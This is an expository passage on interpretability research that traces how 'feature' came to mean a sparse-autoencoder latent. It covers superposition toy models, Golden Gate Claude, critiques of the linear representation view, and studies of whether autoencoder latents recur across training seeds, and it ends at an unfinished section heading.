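Wang and colleagues built the IOI circuit out of whole attention heads. Olah and colleagues had proposed circuits of features in 2020, taking features to be directions in activation space, but nobody had a dependable way to find those directions. In 2022, a toy network gave researchers reason to expect useful directions even where single neurons can't be interpreted. A year later, the sparse autoencoder gave them a way to find candidate directions, and many researchers began to call any direction it found a feature.

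### Three definitions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wanted to show that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. To count features, they had to say what one is, and they weighed three definitions:

- Any function of the input. This lets in too much, because "cat plus car" is as much a function of the input as "cat" is, yet it looks like a mixture of two features.
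- A property of the input that people can understand. This may leave out too much. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that nobody understands yet.
- A property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron.

They wrote the paper with the last definition in mind, though they admitted it is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, since it refers to a larger network that may not exist. They did not insist on it, and added that "it's probably important to not prematurely attach to a definition". Feest gives similar advice about operational definitions in psychology.

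All three definitions make a feature something about the input, which Williams would call a content. The linear representation hypothesis is a separate claim about how a network stores features. It holds that each feature has its own direction, and that the activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Elhage and colleagues argued that this format suits neural networks. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature in one step if the previous layer stores that feature along a direction.

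### A network with known features

The toy network takes a list x of n numbers, squeezes it into a shorter list h of m numbers, and expands that again:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W, a table of weights, is the direction of one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, the same table with its rows and columns swapped, measures how far h lies along each direction. The bias b adds a constant to each result, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, counting errors more heavily for features the experimenters marked as important.

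The experimenters also stipulate that each number in x is one feature. It equals zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, but Elhage and colleagues note that they can study superposition in this network because "we do know what the features are!"

The smallest case has two features and one dimension, with W = (1, −1), so the features point in opposite directions. The input (1, 0) gives h = 1, and the outputs are ReLU(1) = 1 and ReLU(−1) = 0, which is correct. The output is also correct for the input (0, 1). But on the input (1, 1), the features cancel, so h is 0 and both are lost. The arrangement therefore helps only if the features rarely occur together. It also depends on the ReLU, because without it the input (1, 0) would give (1, −1). A purely linear network never gains by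 storing more features than it has dimensions.

### Five features on a plane

A network with two dimensions for five features of varying importance stored more of them as sparsity increased. When every feature was always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

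In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1, a feature with value 1 adds cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to the reading for each neighbour and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 to each of the other two readings. This unwanted contribution is called interference. The table shows its effect when the bias is zero and each active feature has value 1.

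| Active features | Readings for features 1 to 5 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 |

When feature 1 is active alone, ReLU removes the negative interference but leaves 0.31 on both neighbours. A negative bias can remove that too. If the directions have length 1.203, the reading for feature 1 is 1.203² ≈ 1.447 and the readings for its neighbours are 0.447. With a bias of −0.447, the outputs are exactly 1 and 0. This also shrinks weaker features, so a value of 0.5 comes out as 0.28. The trained networks did the same to a lesser degree, with slightly longer directions and a slight negative bias.

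In the last row of the table, features 1 and 3 are active, but the largest output wrongly belongs to feature 2, which is inactive. If each feature is active half the time, two or more of the five are active in 81% of inputs. If each is active 5% of the time, this happens in about 2% of inputs, so errors on those inputs add little to the network's overall error.

Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets. They divided the squared length of the feature's direction by the sum of every feature's squared overlap with that direction, including its own. For the pentagon this is 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 2/5, so the five features together fill the two dimensions. In larger toy networks the values clustered at fractions such as 1/2, for opposite pairs, and 2/3, for triangles. The researchers suspected that such neat geometry was at least partly specific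 to the toy networks.

Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But a network also has to recover the features, and a bound from the mathematics of sparse signals makes this limit much stricter. For n features, each active with probability p, the number of dimensions must be at least proportional to n × p × log(1/p). So for a fixed p, the number of features can grow at most in proportion to the number of dimensions. Lowering p from 1% to 0.1% raises the maximum number of features per dimension almost sevenfold.

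Several outside groups, including researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, replicated the basic results. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the toy network with all features equally important, and distinguishes cases by how many features the network represents. If it represents no more features than it has dimensions, their directions can stay at right angles. If it represents more, the directions have to overlap, and up to a point the network still leaves some features out. These results show that superposition can occur, but Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

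### How a sparse autoencoder works

One possible response to superposition is to train networks that don't have it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried this by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time, and found that the neurons could remain polysemantic. Their example is a model with a single on-or-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the token after A perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training to reduce this loss therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though the model has no superposition, so a polysemantic neuron is not by itself evidence of superposition.

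They turned instead to decomposing the activations of a finished model. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps. The encoder takes the activations x and computes a value for each latent:

fᵢ = ReLU(encoder weightsᵢ · (x − b) + biasᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the latents:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ...

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, and there are usually many more latents than neurons. Training lowers the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the total activity of the latents. The penalty favours using few latents. Fixing the length of each dᵢ prevents training from lowering the penalty just by making the latents tiny and the directions long.

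Take the activations (3, 4), three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), a penalty of 0.2 per unit of activity, and b = 0. Suppose the encoder has learned the weights (1, −0.8), (−1.4, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with a bias of −0.1 for the third latent and none for the others. The first latent computes 3 − 3.2 = −0.2 and the second −4.2 + 4 = −0.2, so ReLU sets both to zero. The third gives 1.8 + 3.2 − 0.1 = 4.9. The decoder returns 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 3.92), which is close to (3, 4).

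| Latent values | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 4.9 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0, 0, 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3, 4, 0 | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Both of the lower rows reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the penalty is smaller for one latent than for two. It is also smaller for a value of 4.9 than for the exact 5, so autoencoders of this type tend to understate how active a latent should be.

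Bricken and colleagues chose a sparse autoencoder partly because they worried that stronger algorithms for the same mathematical problem might be "too strong", recovering features from the activations even when the model itself has no way to use them. An autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as able as the model to read superposed features.

In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge describe an early test of the method. They made up a set of features, combined them into artificial data, and found that a sparse autoencoder recovered directions almost identical to the originals. This is a useful check on the method, but they built the data by adding up directions, so the test cannot show what the method does when a network stores information in some other way. Their first attempt on a small language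 model was inconclusive.

### How a latent gets its label

After training, a latent has only a number. To name it, researchers collect passages on which it is active, propose a description, and test the description on new text. Looking only at strong activations can be misleading, so Bricken and colleagues sampled passages from the whole range of activation strengths.

One of them scored 412 such samples from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. To test more latents and neurons, the team had Anthropic's model Claude write a description of each one from examples, then use only that description to predict its activity on 60 unseen snippets of text. The predictions were considerably better for latents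 than for neurons. In another test, Claude used the descriptions to judge which tokens each latent or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

### From Arabic script to the Golden Gate Bridge

These results came from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activation vectors, and mainly studied one with 4,096. Of that autoencoder's latents, 168 were never active on 100 million examples.

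"Towards Monosemanticity" examines a few latents closely, including one for Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share was 98% when the activation was strong and 25% when it was barely above zero. The latent was inactive on some Arabic tokens, such as the prefix "al-", on which another latent fired. No neuron matched the Arabic script latent, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

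Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Holding such latents at a high value made the model produce text that fitted their labels. These interventions are stronger evidence for the labels than the examples used to write them, because the autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on what later parts of the model do with them. The labels also predicted effects that were not used to find the latents, which was one of the four tests suggested earlier for a new term.

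Bricken and colleagues also tested whether the latents only reflect patterns in the text by shuffling the model's weights and training a new autoencoder on the resulting activations. Many of the new latents responded to a single token, and the team could make little sense of the rest. This suggests that training had given the activations structure that the text alone does not supply, though the comparison relied on the researchers' own interpretation of the latents.

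To measure how much the latents leave out, the team replaced the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This preserved 79% of the MLP's improvement in loss with 4,096 latents and 94.5% with 131,072. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently developed the approach around the same time in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. They trained autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on the residual stream in the middle of the model. The latents they describe respond to the same concept in different languages, and to both concrete instances and abstract discussion of it. Some also respond to images, although the researchers had trained the autoencoders only on text.

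The best-known latent represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues steered the model by clamping latents, which means holding them at a chosen value while the model runs. When they clamped the bridge latent at ten times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This experiment, known as "Golden Gate Claude", shows that the direction can control what the model writes about. It is weaker evidence about the direction's ordinary role, because the latent never reaches such a value in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues had raised a similar worry about patching. An ablation like the one for Arabic script stays closer to normal operation.

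### From hypothesis to instrument

In 2022, "feature" meant a property of the input, and researchers could ask whether networks store such properties as overlapping directions. Bricken and colleagues used the word for the basic directions they hoped make up a model's activations, and then for each latent of their autoencoder. In later papers, it often just means a latent. This operational definition is productive because anyone with the autoencoder can count features, look them up and intervene on them.

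The definition also determines some properties of features in advance. The decoder can only add up directions, so every latent is a direction whatever format the model uses. Finding millions of latents therefore does not confirm that the model stores everything linearly. The researcher also chooses the number of latents. One of the larger autoencoders had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, but this does not establish that the model has a hundred features for "the". Under the 2022 definition, that would depend on what a much larger network would do.

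Bricken and colleagues were aware of the gap and left open whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description. They leaned towards the first view because a second model, trained from a different seed, had similar latents. They also conceded that they had no satisfactory measure of whether an autoencoder was working. One question they used to guide their adjustments was "Do the features seem interpretable?", so the objection to feature visualisation as a test of intelligibility applies here too.

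### Lewis Smith's objection

In 2024 Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, argued that much of this research relied on a stronger hypothesis than its evidence supported. He accepted that networks represent many things as directions. The stronger hypothesis is that they represent everything this way, and that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If that were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model. Smith thought that few researchers would defend this hypothesis outright, but that some plans depended on it, such as the proposal to show that a model is safe by listing all its features and checking them. Elhage and colleagues had presented such a list as a promising tool for safety.

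His first doubt is whether the world divides into simple concepts at all. "Dog" could be one concept or a compound of breeds, and it is not obvious which a catalogue should contain. Adding latents does not settle this. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. An autoencoder with enough latents could instead learn nine, one for each combination, which would not show that the model treats colour and shape separately. The sparsity penalty favours such combinations. If "red" and "triangle" are at right angles and each has the value 1, representing them separately takes 2 units of activity, while a single latent for "red triangle" takes only √2 ≈ 1.41. The earlier example with (3, 4) has the same structure, and its arithmetic does not show whether the third latent is a real feature or a memorised combination. In the extreme case, an autoencoder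 could have one latent for every data point, which would explain nothing.

Smith also argues that a direction may matter to the computation without representing anything in the input or output. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and someone who saw only which inputs made the counter large would struggle to work out what it was for. Smith would rather determine what a direction means from how the network uses it, as Landau and Keren do when they appeal to function.

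His most general argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can behave as if it knows something without storing it anywhere. A chess player might look up an internal statement of how knights move, but some process then has to apply that statement, and the explanation must eventually reach processes that work without consulting another statement. AlphaZero, a chess program, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. If it prefers a move because of a very deep search, the reason may not be stored in any single place in the system. Similarly, finding an Arabic-script latent only begins to explain how a model recognises Arabic, because it doesn't explain how the model computes the latent's value.

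These arguments show only what is possible, and some apply less directly to language models than others. For example, AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure that its designers wrote, and Smith says he would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. There is also a general reason to expect directions. Each layer begins by taking weighted sums, so information it has to use immediately is most convenient along a direction, however the previous layer computed it. But this gives no reason to expect that people can name the directions, or that all of a model's dispositions pass through them. The objection matters most for the plan to list every feature. A researcher who uses latents to find examples of worrying behaviour needs only the weaker claim that some features are directions.

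### Features that are not single directions

A network could in principle pack two properties into one number. Elhage and colleagues give a formula for two values between 0 and 1:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

where ⌊Zx⌋ means Zx rounded down. With Z = 10, x = 0.73 and y = 0.4, t is (7 + 0.4) / 10 = 0.74. The first digit recovers x to within a tenth, and the remaining digits recover y. Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks do this widely. If one did, they would treat the unpacked values as the linear features and study the unpacking as a circuit.

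That reply would accommodate almost any finding. As they note, whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. But the hypothesis has also passed a test it could have failed. Researchers had trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A nonlinear method could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, but a linear method could not. Chris Olah suggested that the model might still store the board linearly in terms of other features, which others could check. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Neel Nanda reports finding directions that represent whether a square belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. When he edited these directions, the model played moves that were legal on the edited board.

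The weekday circle is harder to describe with single directions. If the seven days are evenly spaced and Monday is at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). The first coordinate alone cannot distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, and the second alone puts Thursday between Monday and Tuesday. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* calls such a feature irreducible, because it does not split into separate features of fewer dimensions, and revises the superposition hypothesis to allow for it. The paper used sparse autoencoders to search for irreducible features automatically and found circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Each autoencoder latent has a single direction, so finding the circles required looking at groups of latents together.

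A defender of the linear view can answer that the circle still lies in a plane spanned by two directions. This answer keeps the idea that directions can be added together but gives up the idea that each direction has its own meaning, which is what makes a list of latents useful.

Gupta and colleagues found seven separate states where others had seen a ring, which makes the case less clear. They also point out that in ordinary text, an activation may lie between two days because the preceding words shift every day's position, not because the model represents a time between them. To distinguish these explanations, they collected nearly 50,000 excerpts that end in a weekday and compared versions that differ only in that final day. If the days are separate states, they resemble the pentagon of the toy network, with seven overlapping directions in one plane. However, superposition does not explain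 why the days appear in calendar order or why the models use that order in sums.

### The linear view in 2026

Many examples support the weak version of the linear view, that models represent many things as directions. The strong version, that a catalogue of such directions would explain the whole model, has lost support. In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and that the view he attacked had become much less common. He still considers autoencoders useful for exploring a model, but as an approximation rather than a list of the model's true variables.

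Barez and colleagues include the linear representation and superposition hypotheses among the field's core hypotheses. Their survey also lists ways sparse autoencoders fail. Some latents never activate, some duplicate others, and some split one concept into several or absorb part of another. Latents can also change when researchers retrain the autoencoder with a different seed. Researchers still call the directions that sparse autoencoders find "features", even though much of the hypothesis that inspired this usage has lost support.

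## Whether repeated runs find the same features

If the latents of a sparse autoencoder are features of the model, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find them again. Researchers can check this by repeating the training and changing only the seed, which sets the autoencoder's random starting weights. This tests whether the result is repeatable, but it does not directly test whether the result is valid, because training could produce the same latents every time even if they were not features of the model.

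### Matching two sets of latents

Latents have no fixed order, so the fifth latent of one run may correspond to the nine-thousandth of another. Researchers therefore have to match latents before they can count how many recur. They usually compare the latents' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose run A finds the directions a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a₃ = (0, 0, 1), and run B finds b₁ = (0.96, 0.28, 0), b₂ = (0, 1, 0) and b₃ = (0, 0.28, 0.96). The similarities are:

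| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |

The next step is to pair each latent in A with a different latent in B so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Here the best pairing is a₁ with b₁, a₂ with b₂ and a₃ with b₃, for a total of 2.52. Pairing a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁ instead would lower the total to 1.90. For thousands of latents, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all.

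Researchers then choose a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, two of the three latents in run A have a counterpart and a₂ is an orphan, so the overlap is 67%. If each latent could match its nearest neighbour, a₁ and a₂ would both match b₁ and the overlap would be 100%. Some papers instead report the average similarity of the matched pairs, which is 0.84 here. Three pairs at 0.84 each would have the same average but an overlap of 100%, so the average does not show what share of latents recurs.

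A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows angles of up to about 45 degrees. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so they would rarely meet this threshold.

### How much two runs overlap

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched the latents one-to-one across the two runs, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, the runs shared 42% of their latents. In Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two autoencoders with 131,000 latents shared only 30%. Requiring one-to-one matches made little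 difference, since most latents were matched with their nearest neighbour anyway.

With nine seeds on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight autoencoders. This share fell slowly with each added seed, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

A single run misses latents that people would find intelligible, because many orphans are not noise. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent and scored how well the description separated text that activates the latent from text that does not. Latents that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but many orphans also scored well. One orphan, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other run had a similarity to it of 0.10 and responded to short fragments inside longer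 words.

The overlap also depends on the autoencoder's settings. It fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or allowed more of them to be active at once, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with the ReLU design and activity penalty described earlier overlapped more than TopK autoencoders, which keep the k largest latents for each input and set the rest to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with the ReLU design on GPT-2 small, 94% of latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.7 in another autoencoder of the same size. A figure such as 30% therefore reflects the kind of autoencoder as much as the model.

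### Changing the number of latents

High overlap between runs would not show that the features are the canonical set of units many researchers had hoped to find. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its members splits into smaller parts). They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing autoencoders of different sizes.

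The test for completeness adds single latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller autoencoder already had the information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. If it improves, the latent adds new information. For example, an autoencoder with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the nearest latents in an autoencoder with 768 had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller autoencoder's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, and the larger one's rose from 2.23 to 2.52. Many latents from larger autoencoders added new information, so the smaller autoencoders were incomplete.

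To test whether latents are atomic or are sums of a few parts, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large one. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of smaller autoencoders trained directly on GPT-2. These results support Lewis Smith's argument that a large autoencoder may learn a latent for "red triangle" instead of separate ones for "red" and "triangle".

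The decomposition accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and an autoencoder that favours short sums may find parts no more fundamental than the whole. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their methods identifies canonical units, and they are unsure whether such units exist. But the negative result is fairly secure for GPT-2. Although two autoencoders of the same size can agree on 94% of their latents, one of another size will still divide up the activations differently.

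### Splitting and absorption

A latent in a small autoencoder often corresponds to several narrower ones in a large autoencoder, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give the example of an autoencoder for the model Gemma-2-2B that had one latent for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". They don't consider this a serious problem, because both latents are easy to identify and together cover the tokens that start with the letter.

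Absorption is harder to notice. In another autoencoder for the same model, a latent fired on most tokens that start with S, and anyone looking at examples would have labelled it "starts with S". But it did not fire on the word "short". A different latent, which fired on variants of "short", also carried the information about the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues ablated this "short" latent, the model's preference for the correct first letter dropped far more than when they ablated any other. The effect disappeared when they first removed the part of the latent that lay along the "starts with S" direction.

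The sparsity penalty explains why this happens, as it does for "red triangle". A single latent that combines the directions for "starts with S" and "short" can represent the word "short" with less total activity than two separate latents. The "starts with S" latent must then stay inactive on "short", because otherwise its direction would be added to the sum twice. This works for every occurrence of "short", since the word always starts with S.

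Chanin and colleagues confirmed the explanation using four artificial features and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with another, the autoencoder absorbed the broader feature into the narrower one's latent. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

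If absorption lowers the loss, training favours it whatever the seed. Repeated runs could therefore agree closely on a latent that looks like "starts with S" but fails to activate on "short" every time. This is an inference, not one of their results.

### Controls with random parts

A more basic control is to run the whole procedure on an untrained model. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token in the model. As a further control, they gave each token a new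 random vector every time it appeared.

They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had a language model describe them. They showed the language model text with some tokens marked and asked whether the marks fitted the description. In many settings, especially with larger models, the latents of random transformers scored about as well as those of trained ones. Only the control with fresh vectors stayed near chance. For the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with the difference Bricken and colleagues found when they shuffled the weights of a one-layer transformer.

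The scores can be accurate, because even a random transformer gives the same token the same starting vector each time, and its layers seem to preserve much of this pattern. A latent that fires on one particular word then correctly describes the activations and is easy to put into words. Heap and colleagues found that the latents of random models tended to fire on one or a few tokens, even in deep layers, while those of trained models became less tied to particular tokens with depth. An interpretable latent can therefore reflect a real pattern in the model's activations without revealing anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with those from a randomised model.

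Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one baseline they fixed the decoder directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder. In a third they let the directions move during training, but only as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders on standard tests:

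| Test | Baselines with random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting known concepts from latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues tried the third baseline because they noticed that an ordinary autoencoder's loss levels off early, while its directions are still near their random starting values. That would help explain why the latents depend on the seed, since runs that start from different directions and move only a little end up with different latents.

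They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, some common and most rare. Four types of autoencoder, each with the right number of latents and the right sparsity, explained about 71% of the variance. Yet three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions that generated the data.

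### Consistency as a requirement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues respond to the disagreement between runs by asking the field to measure it and bring it down. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025), they argue that without consistency nobody can replicate a circuit built from latents, and researchers have to interpret every new autoencoder from scratch. They propose reporting a score with each autoencoder:

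consistency = (|cos(a₁, b₁)| + |cos(a₂, b₂)| + ... + |cos(aₙ, bₙ)|) / n

where the pairs come from the best one-to-one matching. The vertical bars remove minus signs, so opposite directions count as a match. For the two runs in the example above, the score is 0.84.

To show that high consistency is possible, Song and colleagues use a theorem about when a sparse description is unique. Two autoencoders must have the same directions, apart from their order and scaling, if the following conditions hold:

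- Each describes every input with at most k active latents.
- Each rebuilds the activations without error.
- In each, different combinations of at most k latents never produce the same activations.
- The data include a large, specific variety of combinations.

TopK autoencoders meet the first condition by design, and Song and colleagues argue that their training encourages the second and third. The last is far out of reach in practice. The number of examples the theorem requires is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents. For 16 latents and k = 3, that is 3 × 560² = 940,800 examples, and for 16,384 latents it exceeds 10²⁴, even with k = 3. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In a test with 16 artificial features, 50,000 examples were enough for TopK autoencoders to match the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard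 ReLU autoencoder. The theorem shows why runs can agree, but it doesn't guarantee that they will for a language model.

On Pythia-160M, TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents reached a consistency of about 0.80. About 83% of the matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Pairs with high similarity tended to have similar descriptions, which suggests that the score captures more than geometry.

Paulo and Belrose had found only 42% overlap for TopK autoencoders on the same model and ranked TopK below the ReLU design for stability, whereas Song and colleagues rank it above. Song and colleagues used half as many latents, studied a different part of the model, made a less demanding comparison, and chose the settings that gave the highest consistency for each type of autoencoder. These differences could contribute to the conflicting results, but the two studies do not show which matters most.

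If researchers adopted this proposal strictly, "feature" would mean a direction that recurs across runs. That would exclude accidents of a single run, but it would also make rare features less likely to qualify. In the Pythia autoencoders, the average similarity between matched latents was 0.96 for those that fired most often and 0.51 for those that fired least. A rare latent may fail to recur because it is an artefact, or because the autoencoder had too few latents to represent every rare feature. Song and colleagues leave improving the consistency of rare but potentially critical features to future research.

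Their own experiments include a case where low consistency is misleading. They gave an autoencoder 160 latents for only 80 true features. The best match for each true feature had an average similarity of 0.95, so the runs recovered the true features closely, but two runs agreed with each other at only 0.77. With spare latents, several directions can represent the same feature about equally well, and different runs settle on different ones.

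### Keeping latents close to the data

Another approach is to restrict where latents may point instead of selecting for agreement. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, first measured how much autoencoders for image models vary with the random seed. On the vision model DINOv2, the average similarity between matched TopK directions was 0.54. In *Archetypal SAEs* (2025), a blog post about the research, they say a score of this size means that almost half of the concepts are replaced between one day's training and the next. The average does not imply that, because it could also result from every direction moving by about 57 degrees.

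To make repeated runs agree more closely, Fel and colleagues make each latent's direction a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. If the only activations were (1, 0) and (0, 1), a latent could be (0.3, 0.7) but not (−1, 0). Storing weights for hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, so they group the activations into 32,000 clusters and average the cluster centres instead. A relaxed version, which lets each direction depart slightly from the average, raised stability on DINOv2 to 0.93 and reconstructed the activations about as well as a TopK autoencoder did.

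Fel and colleagues intend this restriction to exclude directions that no real activation resembles, and they cite the interpretability illusion described by Makelov and colleagues. In the toy network from that debate, every input produces hidden units of the form (x, 0, x), so every weighted average has that form too. The restriction rules out the suspicious direction v, which relies on the silent unit H2. It also rules out H3 alone, (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues regard as the unit that really carries the signal. Only the direction (1, 0, 1) remains. A feature under this definition is typical of the activations, but it is not always the part that later layers use.

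Part of the gain in stability may also come from the starting point. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts at a cluster centre rather than at a random position, so if the runs shared the same centres, they also started from the same directions. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about the public autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, which all started from the same seed. Another group had matched the latents of neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think this result probably depends on the shared seed.

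### Stable methods that miss the objects

Fel and colleagues also compared autoencoders with older ways of describing data as a sum of parts, including two forms of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). They tested whether each method could recover known objects. For this they made collages of four objects, such as types of gem, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and passed them through an image model. They then checked how accurately the best single latent for each object indicated whether that object was in the picture. The results for DINOv2 were:

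| Method | Stability across seeds | Variance explained | Accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 0.54 | 90% | 0.81 |
| ReLU autoencoder | 0.71 | 84% | 0.80 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.93 | 67% | 0.83 |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55% | 0.76 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.93 | 89% | 0.94 |

Convex NMF is among the most repeatable methods here, but it explains the least variance and is the worst at recovering the objects. Its accuracy of 0.76 overstates how well it recovers them, because a latent that never fires would be right about 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20, if all objects are equally common. The TopK autoencoder is far less stable but does better on both measures of quality. A researcher who chose a method by stability alone could therefore get a consistent set of directions that describes the model badly. Similarly, the agreement among Regnault's air thermometers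 did not show that their readings were accurate.

The archetypal autoencoder does well in every column, so its stability does not seem to reduce its accuracy. The collage test is only partial evidence of validity, because it measures whether latents separate the objects the experimenters chose, and an image model might represent gems by colour and shape instead. Fel and colleagues therefore also compared the latents with known parts of an image model, the directions its final layer uses to assign categories. On the model ViT with 32,000 latents, the average similarity between each category's direction and its closest latent was 0.50 for the relaxed archetypal version and 0.29 for TopK. This advantage depended on the settings, and with 512 latents the most relaxed version did worse than TopK on another model, ConvNeXt.

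### Several useful decompositions

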